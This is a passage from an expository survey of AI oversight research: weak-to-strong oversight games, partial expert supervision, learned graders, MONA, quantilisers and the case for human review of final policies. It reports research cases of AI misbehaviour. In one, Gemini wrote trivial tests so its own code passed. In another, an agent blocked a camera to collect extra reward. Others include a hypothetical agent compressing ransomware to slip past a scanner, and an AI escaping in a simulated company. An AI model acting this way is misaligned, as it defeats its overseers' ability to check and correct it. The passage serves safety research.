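| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
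|---|---|---|
| Mafia | With four other villagers, identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after reading two debaters' arguments | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction that the Houdini has put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge guessing at random would succeed half the time. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens.

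These figures already allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, as in recursive reward modelling. Every step has to succeed. Suppose skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, $g$ is the total gap, $a$ is the Guard's advantage over an equally able Houdini and $n$ is the number of steps. The chance of success is then

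$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(g/n \,-\, a)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

With $g = 800$ and $a = 400$, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, while each of four smaller steps succeeds 76% of the time and all four succeed 33% of the time. With $a = 0$, a single step succeeds 1% of the time and all four smaller steps succeed only 0.3% of the time. Working in small steps therefore helps only if the task gives the overseer an advantage.

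The games are simple, and the Houdinis misbehaved because a prompt told them to. The hidden malfunctions were often obvious to people. Engels and colleagues also assume that the fitted lines hold beyond the models they tested and that the steps are independent, although a mistake at one step could easily cause another later. The percentages are best read as showing that the gap and the type of task both matter a great deal.

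### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert can judge an answer, but several experts can each judge part of it. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure it isn't heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such partial judgements to estimate how often an AI system is right.

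Each question has $K$ possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The researcher picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the correct answer is the one in her field. If she says no, that answer is ruled out. Let $q$ be the share of these questions on which the AI system avoids the ruled-out answer. Its estimated accuracy is

$$\hat{A} = (K-1)\,q - (K-2).$$

Suppose there are four possible answers, and the system picks the ruled-out one on 10 questions out of 100. The ruled-out answer is always wrong, and the system picks it in a third of the cases where it answers wrongly. Those 10 picks therefore suggest about 30 wrong answers, or an accuracy of 70%. The formula gives the same result: $3 \times 0.9 - 2 = 0.7$.

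This estimate is less precise than one based on knowing every correct answer. With 100 questions, its standard error is 9 percentage points instead of 4.6. To match the more precise estimate, researchers need $1 + (K-2)/A$ times as many questions, where $A$ is the true accuracy. That is 3.9 times as many here, and 12.4 times as many with ten possible answers.

Researchers must choose the specialist at random. If they always asked one whose field was obviously irrelevant, the system would never pick the ruled-out answer and would appear to be 100% accurate. Specialists' mistakes also have a magnified effect on the estimate. With four possible answers, the estimate falls by three percentage points for every 1% of questions on which a specialist wrongly rejects the system's correct answer.

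Yin and colleagues also used the estimate as a score in an automatic search for better ways to organise an AI agent system, and the system's performance improved. Partial verdicts can therefore guide improvement as well as measure it. But the method scores a system over many questions and doesn't show which individual answers are right. It also needs a list of possible answers that includes the correct one, and no such list would exist for a new kind of plan. A specialist also can't rule out a fault that arises only from how two fields interact.

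### Making a few expert reviews go further

In other cases experts can judge the work well, but there are too few of them. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tries to solve this problem of feedback coverage by collecting fewer but more detailed judgements. An expert reviews an output in writing and scores it. A cheaper model, the *grader*, learns from these reviews and scores everything else. When the policy starts to exploit the grader, the expert gives online feedback, which the grader also learns from.

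They tested this on two tasks that have no answer key. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. For comparison, they trained each model with an expert score for every output. The table gives the share of the resulting improvement that each cheaper method achieved.

| How the grader learned | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert reviews, with training stopped at its best point | 8% | 39% |
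| Instructions or examples in its prompt, drawn from reviews | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer reviews | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Further training on the reviews | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For stories, the method that used the fewest expert reviews needed about 3,000. At ten minutes each, these would take an expert 500 hours instead of 25,000. For research plans, changing the prompt did no better than using no reviews. Further training worked for both stories and research plans, but policies exploited a grader sooner if it had learned from the expert's scores without the written reasons.

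However, the "expert" was a stronger AI model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, and its scores also defined success. If that model had consistently overrated a certain type of plan, the resulting mistakes would have looked like progress. The results are good evidence that a grader can learn from few reviews, but they do not show whether the reviews are right.

Knowing which outputs most need an expert's attention would help. Ye and Benton tried picking the outputs on which the grader's scores varied most, and those on which its scores differed most from the expert's, but neither method worked better than picking at random.

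Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had more success with a different aim, flagging wrong answers. They measure how much probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the second model assigned a lower probability to a wrong answer than to a correct one 73% of the time, on average. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer only 59% of the time, because models are often confident when they are wrong. But no model had more than 8 billion parameters, and on some trivia questions the first model's own uncertainty was better at identifying wrong answers. If both models share a misconception, the second will not rate the first's wrong answer as improbable.

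### Rewards that need no judge

The most ambitious form of help removes people from the scoring altogether. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey this approach in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, run code against tests, check a formal proof, or observe whether an action had the intended effect. AlphaGo likewise learned Move 37 without anyone having to approve it.

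Yang and colleagues still see a role for people, whose work moves from judging outputs to setting objectives, building environments and auditing the results. They also warn that scoring becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. Some automatic methods reward a model for being confident or for giving the same answer in several attempts. When repeated answers are rewarded, a model that makes the same mistake every time would get the full score.

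A good automatic check establishes that the output meets the stated criterion, but that criterion may not be the one people want. In the Backdoor Code game, for example, a successful Houdini produces a program that passes all the original tests but fails on an input of Houdini's choosing. The program can pass because the tests, though correct, don't cover that input.

Tests can also check for the wrong thing. Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, and the arguments revealed that some tests did not match the written instructions. They then made a corrected version. An agent trained on the original tests could have lost reward for following the instructions.

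Measurements raise the same problem outside software. A trial can show conclusively that a drug lowers blood pressure, but patients mainly want to know whether they will live longer. An agent that searches for drugs and is rewarded only for lowering blood pressure gets no extra reward for finding one that also extends life. Automatic checks therefore reduce how much people have to judge, often enormously, but people still have to judge whether each check measures what they care about.

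### Whether the help keeps up

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, is optimistic about feedback on questions that people find too hard. He expects stronger AI systems to bring better tools for understanding such questions, including assistants like those used in recursive reward modelling. He also thinks that by the time questions become that hard, people will probably have settled the simpler parts of what they want, and that doing so will probably have averted the risk of an existential catastrophe.

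Some of the evidence supports him. In three of the four games that Engels and colleagues studied, greater general ability improved the overseer's play more than its opponent's. Debate helped in the most capable pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, policies fooled the larger of two judges from the same model family less thoroughly, and across the 12 combinations, judges that were better at telling right from wrong were fooled less. If this resistance depends on the judge's own ability, improving the judge helps even as the policy improves. But 12 combinations were too few to show whether the judge's own ability or the gap between judge and policy explains the results.

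Other results show assisted or automated judges doing worse as agents get stronger. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested models with 7 to 72 billion parameters as judges of whether an agent had deceived its user, in all 16 combinations of judge and agent size. Judges became less accurate as the agents grew, and asking them to reason step by step didn't reliably help. A method that uses formal verification stayed above 90% accuracy, even with the smallest judge and the largest agent, so the loss is avoidable when somebody can state the requirement formally. For other requirements, estimates by Engels and colleagues also suggest that oversight gets worse as the capability gap widens, because the stronger agent gains more from the gap than the overseer can make up.

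All these judges were AI models, which can improve along with the agents. A person's unaided ability stays roughly the same, so the tools have to make up the whole difference as the agents improve. A better critic helps only if the person can check its objections. If those become too technical, she ends up repeating an opinion she hasn't tested, as gpt-oss-20B did. She would then need some other reason to trust the critic, which is itself an agent that someone had to train and evaluate.

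Shah's second argument works best for hard questions about values, but many hard questions in oversight are about facts. Someone reviewing a long program may know that she wants code without hidden flaws and still be unable to tell whether she has it.

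## Restricting the agent to behaviour people can judge

If people still can't judge some of an agent's behaviour, even with better tools, developers can try to restrict the agent to behaviour people can judge. This usually reduces performance somewhat.

The most developed method of this kind is MONA, short for Myopic Optimisation with Non-myopic Approval, which Farquhar and colleagues designed at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows from it. MONA gives it credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's opinion, formed in advance, of whether it is a good idea. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training teaches it only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer. (The idea of training on approval is older. Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014.)

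### Where the agent's foresight comes from

Let $s_i$ be the situation at step $i$, $a_i$ the action, $r$ the reward, $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards and $T$ the last step. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right].$$

The second term produces the planning. If an action earns nothing now but leads to high rewards later, training reinforces it, whether or not anyone understands why it works.

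Myopic optimisation drops the second term and maximises only $r(s_i,a_i)$, which is the same as setting $\gamma$ to 0. But a purely myopic agent has trouble with any task that needs preparation. If a robot earns a point for delivering a parcel, nothing rewards it for picking the parcel up. MONA therefore adds an approval term and maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer approves of picking up the parcel, so the robot learns to do it.

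How well such an agent can perform depends on the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if $r^A$ equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn after the action, MONA finds the best policy. If $r^A$ equals the future reward that an expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it picks the action that leaves the expert in the best position, and the expert might not have thought of that action. Both results assume exact approval and measure success by the reward the designers wrote down, which may differ from the true reward.

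### What the incentive theorem says

The main theoretical result concerns *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over some quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. In a causal diagram, this means a path runs from the action, through the quantity, to something that counts towards the objective.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects all later situations and rewards, and the objective counts all those rewards, so the agent has a control incentive over everything from the current step to the end. Under MONA, the objective for an action counts only the immediate reward and the approval. The agent therefore has a control incentive over the current step's situation, reward and approval, but not over anything in later steps, so it gains nothing by setting up a reward hack for later.

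The theorem does not remove the agent's incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a poor action look wise. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) warns that models trained on approval may produce ideas that sound convincing but turn out to be bad. If the flaws take years to appear, the method will look better than it is until then.

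The theorem also doesn't prove that the agent will never carry out a multi-step reward hack. The first step of a hack might earn approval for an unrelated reason, and the agent could then exploit the resulting position. A model might also pursue reward hacks because of a character it acquired in other training. Farquhar and colleagues think hacks found by accident are much less dangerous than hacks found by search, but they could not prove it. They could not even show that an agent always earns more reward as it looks further ahead. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

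### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, the language model that learned to write trivial tests for its own code, on 649 short Python problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. They prompted it to act as a bad programmer because it was already so good at these problems that training would otherwise have had little to improve.

For each problem, the model wrote ten tests and then a program. A fixed model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards, and the researchers ran each method with ten random seeds.

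The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both get full marks, worth 0.1, and the program passes 60% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model on the total, which is 0.7 with thorough tests and 1.1 with trivial ones, so it teaches the model to write trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the score for the tests, which is 0.1 either way, so it doesn't push the model towards trivial tests.

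After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Both agents tried trivial tests during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced them.

The ordinary agent earned higher observed reward, but the MONA agent did much better on good tests that neither agent had seen, with ten to twenty such tests per problem.

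This is strong evidence that the incentive matters, because nothing else differed between the two methods. It is weaker evidence about harder tasks, since the problems were easy, the task had only two steps, and the unusual prompt may have affected what the model tried. The approval did not reward thorough tests. The MONA agent probably kept writing reasonable tests because it had written them from the start and training gave it no reason to stop. If the model had begun with trivial tests, this approval would not have corrected it.

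### A box in front of the camera

Farquhar and colleagues studied longer plans in a toy world called Camera Dropbox, a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can first block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

Each box earns 1 point and each step costs 0.01. If the intended route takes $n$ steps and the two-box route takes $m$, their returns are $1 - 0.01n$ and $2 - 0.01m$. The two-box route wins if

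$$2 - 0.01m > 1 - 0.01n, \quad\text{or}\quad m - n < 100.$$

The two-box route has the higher return as long as it takes fewer than 100 more steps than the one-box route. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so this is true whenever the agent can finish the two-box route. For example, if the one-box route takes 6 steps and the two-box route takes 20, their returns are 0.94 and 1.80.

For the approval, the researchers worked out a policy that always pushes in just one box, and calculated how well it would do from each position. Suppose a push towards the hole leaves five more steps to go and a push towards the camera leaves at least ten. The push towards the hole gets an approval of 0.95, and the push towards the camera gets at most 0.90. A MONA agent therefore pushes the box towards the hole, because the second box's point does not count towards its choice. (If it found the camera already blocked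 and a second box at the edge of the hole, it would still earn an immediate point for pushing that box in.)

MONA optimises only one step ahead, but researchers can also include the rewards of the next few steps before relying on approval. As the researchers extended this horizon, the agent blocked the camera more often. When they added random errors to the approval, a one-step agent performed the task less reliably and needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with large errors, they found a horizon at which the agent did the task well without blocking the camera.

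In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could safely look. In a real system, nobody knows how many steps the shortest reward hack takes, so designers would have to choose a horizon cautiously.

The researchers also started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this behaviour, so the method can correct an agent that already uses the trick as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

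### Why approval must not depend on results

If the overseer in Camera Dropbox watches each episode to the end and bases approval of each push on the points that follow it, the push towards the camera gets credit for both boxes. The agent is still formally myopic, but the approval it receives includes the future rewards that MONA was supposed to leave out.

Having someone else finish the task does not solve the problem. In a third experiment, on simulated loan applications, ordinary reinforcement learning led the agent to make hidden use of applicants' nationality. MONA avoided this, but the behaviour returned when approval depended on decisions that a fixed model made from the agent's summaries. The agent could learn how to influence the fixed model, so it did not need to coordinate with its own later steps.

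Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of setting approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer sets approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well they could finish the task themselves after this action | Excludes plans the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next | Excludes actions whose use the overseer can't see |
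| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and scores the result | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
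| Lets the agent finish the real task and scores the result | Same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments. It is less restrictive than the first because people can often recognise a useful step in a plan they could not have carried out. Hindsight feedback belongs near the bottom of the table because it scores simulated outcomes.

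### Learned approval

The approval in Camera Dropbox was unusually reliable because it came from a policy that already did the right thing. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) tested approval learned by a model. One classifier estimated the chance that an action belonged to intended behaviour, another the chance that it belonged to reward hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates.

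| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Heath reran a simpler version of the experiment but did not retrain these two agents at full length, so the match with the original result does not independently confirm it.

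The bottom row is new but hard to interpret. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole is unlikely to manage the longer two-box route. The absence of hacking may therefore mean that the learned approval was safe, or only that it was too poor to teach the agent much. Heath acknowledges both possibilities. Longer training could produce a useful agent or bring the hacking back.

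### Quantilisers

Another way to restrain an agent is to limit how selective it can be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced a proposal of this kind by Jessica Taylor, one of its researchers. It gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings even if that causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the *quantiliser*, chooses a high-scoring action, not necessarily the best, from among actions people already trust.

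The designers start with a trusted distribution $D$, such as how often careful people would take each action. The quantiliser ranks these actions by reward and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to how common each is in $D$. With $q = 1$ it imitates people, and as $q$ approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action that people might take.

If $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantiliser picks action $a$, then $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. Now let $h(a)$ be any harm that the reward leaves out, with $h(a)$ never below zero. It follows that

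$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{D}[h]}{q}.$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what it would be if the agent simply imitated people.

With $q = 0.01$, the quantiliser is at most 100 times as likely as people are to choose a disastrous plan. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of the plans people make would cause a disaster. The top 1% of 100,000 plans contains 1,000 plans. In the worst case the disastrous plan is one of them, and the quantiliser has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it. But if 1 in 100 ordinary plans is disastrous, every plan in the top 1% could be, and the bound no longer limits the risk.

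If quality follows a normal distribution and the reward measures it correctly, a plan from the top 1% is on average 2.67 standard deviations better than an ordinary one. The best of 10,000 plans would be 3.85 standard deviations better on average. So the agent gives up about 1.2 standard deviations of quality in return for a limit on harm.

A quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ can never choose an action more than 100 times as often as the trusted distribution does. In this respect it is stricter than a KL penalty, which can let a policy choose a rare action hundreds of millions of times as often as its reference policy does. But the limit applies to each selection, so a quantiliser that picks three steps separately can choose a particular sequence up to $100^3$, or a million, times as often as the trusted distribution does. To keep the factor at 100, it has to rank and sample whole plans.

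### Where the trusted actions come from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the trusted distribution to a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. An apple picked at random is very likely safe even if nobody has checked it, but the apple with the highest score may not be, because the scoring rule could favour rotten ones. The paper raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from but does not settle it.

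Records of human behaviour are the obvious source, but they may hide the harm that matters. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) divides performance into the reward the designers stated and everything they left unstated. Suppose half of people's usual actions gain 10 points on the unstated part and the other half lose 10. These average to zero, so people's behaviour looks fine. But the 1% of actions that score highest on the stated reward might all come from the harmful half, in which case the quantiliser would lose 10 points every time.

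Carey proves that quantilisers give the best guarantee when the size of the unstated benefits has a known limit. If unstated effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only straightforward imitation has any guarantee.

He also compared quantilisers with imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning in three games, using human play as the trusted distribution. The reinforcement learning agents exploited the stated reward in all three. For example, a simulated hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilisers outperformed the reinforcement learning agents on the true reward in every game.

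The comparison with imitation was less favourable. With $q = 0.01$, the quantiliser hopped much better than an imitator, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitators in the other two games, including pinball, the only game with a theoretical guarantee. The guarantee assumes that the agent samples exactly from the top fraction, but a real agent must learn that behaviour from recordings. For the hopping robot, the top 1% of 3,835 recordings gives the agent only about 38 to learn from.

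Choosing $q$ is also difficult. Lowering it improves performance but allows more harm, and designers who can't detect reward hacking have little evidence about where to set it.

### Stopping or asking in unfamiliar situations

A restriction can also apply only in situations that the agent's training did not prepare it for. Hubinger describes an agent trained for one narrow task with a learned reward. The agent also learns to recognise situations too far outside its training and halts when it meets one, so the learned reward has to be right only about situations in which the agent continues.

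The trigger could be a detector that compares each new situation with the training data, or disagreement among several reward models. Designers set a threshold, and when the measure crosses it, the agent either stops or asks a person what to do.

Asking a person is useful when they could judge the behaviour but have not yet had the chance. For example, a delivery robot that reaches a flooded path can show it to someone who will see the problem at once. Asking helps much less when the person cannot judge the behaviour. Stopping does not depend on anyone's judgement, but it has to be safe, as it usually is for a delivery robot but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

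The threshold also determines how much work people have to do. Suppose an agent meets 10,000 situations a day, and ten of them are both new and dangerous. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly stops the agent in 1% of the others raises about 109 alarms, of which about 100 are false. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in 92% of the cases they check may start approving cases without much thought. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the agent would carry on in more of the dangerous situations.

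All such triggers detect unfamiliar behaviour, which is not the same as behaviour that is hard to judge. A detector would let through a familiar-looking program with one subtle flaw, so nobody would be asked to review it.

Training can also teach an agent to avoid triggering the detector. If the agent loses reward when it is stopped, ordinary reinforcement learning favours behaviour that the detector classifies as familiar. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to make money by sending out ransomware. A scanner on outgoing code would probably catch it at first, but if developers then train the agent against the scanner, it may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn the trick, because the overseer would not see compressing the code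 as a better idea.

### When the loss of performance is worth it

All these methods can exclude an excellent strategy that people would not have recognised, such as Move 37. In Go, this would have weakened the agent's play without any benefit, because the rules already score the result correctly.

For tasks without an exact score, the value of restraint depends on what the excluded strategies are like. Suppose a fraction $p$ of them would bring a gain $G$ and the rest would cause a loss $L$. Excluding them all is better on average if

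$$p < \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

If the loss is 20 times the gain, restricting the agent is better unless more than about 95% of the strategies are good. If the loss and the gain are equal, restricting it is better only if most of the strategies are bad. Any estimate of $p$ will be rough because people cannot evaluate these strategies. The size of the possible loss is often easier to estimate. For example, a bad film recommendation wastes an evening, while a bad change to a power grid's control system could leave a city without electricity.

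Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of 2025, because they thought those systems could do only limited harm and that developers could probably detect and correct reward hacking before it became catastrophic. They advised improving monitoring first. They made an exception for safety properties so important that even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable, if developers don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They expect their general advice to change once systems can hide their failures or make correction impractical.

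Google DeepMind researchers are less hopeful about methods that make an agent search less hard overall. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they argue that this would weaken the agent's planning and action in general and probably not be worthwhile. They favour short-horizon training because it need not reduce performance on short tasks. MONA also comes from Google DeepMind, so their support is not independent.

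### Errors within a single step

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that take only one step. In the test-writing experiment, the agent could have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Flattery by a chatbot is also a one-step hack, because each flattering reply earns its reward immediately.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this objection. They answer that people usually find single-step errors easier to detect, and that designers can make the steps smaller until people can judge each one accurately. AI critics and other assistants could help people judge the steps, so MONA complements scalable oversight.

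This answer is convincing where a task divides naturally into small steps, such as individual purchases or edits to a document. It is less convincing for a strongly superhuman agent, which might do great damage in a single action. The researchers concede that the steps might then have to be very short, and that nobody knows how much this would reduce performance. Shorter steps also require more approvals, which makes training more expensive.

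### Competition

A developer that restrains its agent may lose customers to one that does not. Hubinger distinguishes two ways this can happen. The safer training method may be too slow or expensive for the developer to keep its lead, or the finished system may be unable to do what customers want. An agent that halts outside one narrow task clearly has the second problem if customers want a general assistant. A proposal too uncompetitive for developers to use does little for safety, and Hubinger points out that doing nothing would also be perfectly safe in the narrow sense of causing no catastrophe directly.

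One reply is that developers could use ordinary reinforcement learning where results are easy to check and keep MONA for long tasks with vague goals and high stakes. In those tasks, some of the performance they give up may not be real. For example, the MONA agent in the test-writing experiment wrote better programs than the unrestrained agent.

But the customer would have to be able to tell that the MONA agent's programs were better. The unrestrained agent scored higher on its own tests, and people who cannot judge an agent's work lack good separate tests. Competition on observed reward would therefore penalise the MONA agent.

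## The case for human review of the final policy

There are four main arguments that people should review the final policy before release, rather than assume it is acceptable because people approved the reward and training maximised it.

### Approving a reward and approving a policy

When a person approves a reward, she has in mind behaviour that it scores correctly, but the agent may find behaviour she hadn't thought of. In Camera Dropbox, the task is to push a box into a hole, and the agent gets a point for each box in the hole. That reward sounds sensible, but the policy that maximises it blocks the camera first.

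Suppose a reward model scores 10,000 plans and gets only one badly wrong, giving the highest score to a harmful plan. An auditor who checks 100 scores at random has a 1% chance of checking that plan. An agent that picks the highest-scoring plan will pick the harmful one every time, so anyone who watches the agent will see that plan immediately.

The reward also does not determine which policy training will produce. In the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, training against the same reward model produced good policies after a little optimisation and worse ones after a lot. Casper and colleagues point out that when a reward model is judged by the policy it produces, the result depends on choices such as the learning algorithm and the amount of computing power, and that nobody knows which of these choices matter most.

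Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, criticise this way of judging reward models because it mixes the quality of the reward with other influences. That is a drawback for someone trying to improve the reward model, but an advantage for someone deciding on a release, because users will get the policy with all those influences included. Leike and colleagues discuss how to establish trust in the trained agent, as well as how to learn a reward and optimise it.

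The argument for human review is strongest for faults that show up often. If the policy misbehaves in only one situation in 10,000, a reviewer who watches it in 100 random situations has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault.

### Correcting errors as they accumulate

Rohin Shah supports continued human feedback with a comparison to control theory, the study of how to keep something like a car or an aircraft on course. To program a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors, a programmer would have to predict the weather, the friction of the road and the movements of every other car, and errors in these predictions would add up along the way. A car with sensors only has to detect that it is drifting and steer back. A reward fixed in advance is like the plan for the car without sensors, because it has to be right about every situation that might arise.

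A simple model shows how much feedback can help. Let $x_t$ be the car's distance from its intended path after $t$ steps, starting from zero. Let $w_t$ be the new error at that step, which is never larger than $W$, and let $k$ be the share of the deviation that the car corrects each time:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t + w_t.$$

Without feedback, $k$ is 0 and the deviation can reach $nW$ after $n$ steps. With feedback, it always stays below $W/k$. If each step adds at most 1 metre of error, the car without sensors could be 100 metres off after 100 steps, while a car that corrects half its deviation at each step stays less than 2 metres off.

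This depends on the sensor being accurate. If it misreads the car's position by a constant amount, the car settles about that far from the intended path, and more frequent readings don't help. Human feedback has the same limit, because a mistake that all reviewers share stays in the result.

A review before release is also only one reading. It can catch errors that built up during training, but the comparison supports repeated reviews, including some after release, more strongly than a single one. Shah himself mentions two ways the comparison fails. An agent that maximises its current estimate of the reward may have a reason to stop people from changing that estimate, whereas a car has no reason to interfere with its sensors. The car's programmer also knows the destination, while people are still working out what they want.

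### What people want from the policy

Any competent judge, human or machine, could in principle notice a blocked camera or correct a drift, so the case for human reviewers in particular depends on who gets to decide what counts as good behaviour. Researchers at Google DeepMind made this case in a blog post, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, 2024), and in a paper of the same title (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025).

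Bridgers and colleagues argue that human values keep changing, and that an AI system which predicts them well in familiar situations is unlikely to know what people want in completely new ones. They also argue that people are, by definition, the source of information about human values, by which they mean that an action cannot be in line with human values if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions. They accept that hurried or badly informed people often fail to describe their values accurately.

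Human review of the final policy lets people decide about things they could not have had an opinion on earlier, because they gave their ratings before anyone had seen what the trained agent could do. For example, someone who rated an assistant's political advice highly may feel differently about an assistant that gives the same advice to a hundred million people before an election.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, agreed that people are the source of information about human values but doubted that they need to hold a review. He argued that a committee is a physical system, so a good enough AI system could predict its verdict and act on the prediction. If the prediction is accurate, the meeting is unnecessary, and holding it gives the AI system more opportunity to manipulate people. He also thought it hopeless to try to make people's judgements accurate, because their conclusions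 depend on things like how the arguments are framed. He would rather have AI systems learn a notion of human values that is robust to people's inconsistency and disagreement.

Bridgers and colleagues asked in reply how anyone would know the predictions were accurate. People would have to check them, although they might have less to do once the system had proved reliable. This is a good reply, and checking takes more meetings than one might expect. If a predictor has matched the committee in all 50 cases checked, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6% (at 95% confidence), and higher for a policy unlike any of those 50.

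By this argument, people should have the last word on whether they want what a policy does, but somebody first has to find out what it does. Similarly, a patient can decide whether a drug's side effects are worth it, but she can't tell by looking at the pill whether the factory contaminated it.

Jain and colleagues give two further reasons for keeping people involved. Human and AI raters may have different weaknesses, so an agent would find it harder to exploit both. An AI rater could also deliberately sabotage the process. People can do that too, but societies have much more experience guarding against dishonest people.

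### Keeping a harmful choice reversible

A developer that rejects a policy before release can reverse that decision later. If it releases a harmful policy instead, it may be able to withdraw the policy, but it can't undo the harm already done, such as a leak of private data. If it has published the model's weights, it can't even withdraw the policy, because other people have copies. Review before release is therefore the last chance to catch a mistake while it is still easy to correct.

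The case for reviewing the final policy assumes that the policy can't do serious harm before the review, but a policy that acts on real systems during training or testing may do so. The case is also weaker for harm that builds up slowly and is easy to notice. For example, a developer would probably learn more about an annoying chatbot from a small trial release than from a long review.

### If people could not judge it in training

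All four arguments face the same objection. If people couldn't judge the agent's behaviour during training, there seems to be no reason to think they could judge it at the end. Judging the final policy may even be harder, because training has favoured flaws that the raters failed to notice. Casper and colleagues therefore expect failures in training and evaluation to be correlated.

One argument for reviewing the final policy is that reviewers can spend more time on each case. Collecting 10,000 comparisons at a minute each takes about 167 hours. In that time, reviewers could spend more than eight hours on each of 20 cases. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people with no time limit determined the correct answers, and evaluators with three minutes often got them wrong.

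More people and more practice also help, but only modestly. Jain and colleagues had 475 people check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. If raters' mistakes had been independent and all the sentences equally hard, a majority of just five votes would have been right about 90% of the time, so raters evidently tended to get the same sentences wrong. When people from the same pool did the task again with more practice, individual accuracy was 82.7%.

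The reviewers can also be different people from the raters, preferably experts. This helps to the extent that they make different mistakes from the raters. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how correlated the errors of people and AI models were on 3,957 questions related to oversight, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. The correlation between the committees' errors and Sonnet's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and those of Google's Gemini.

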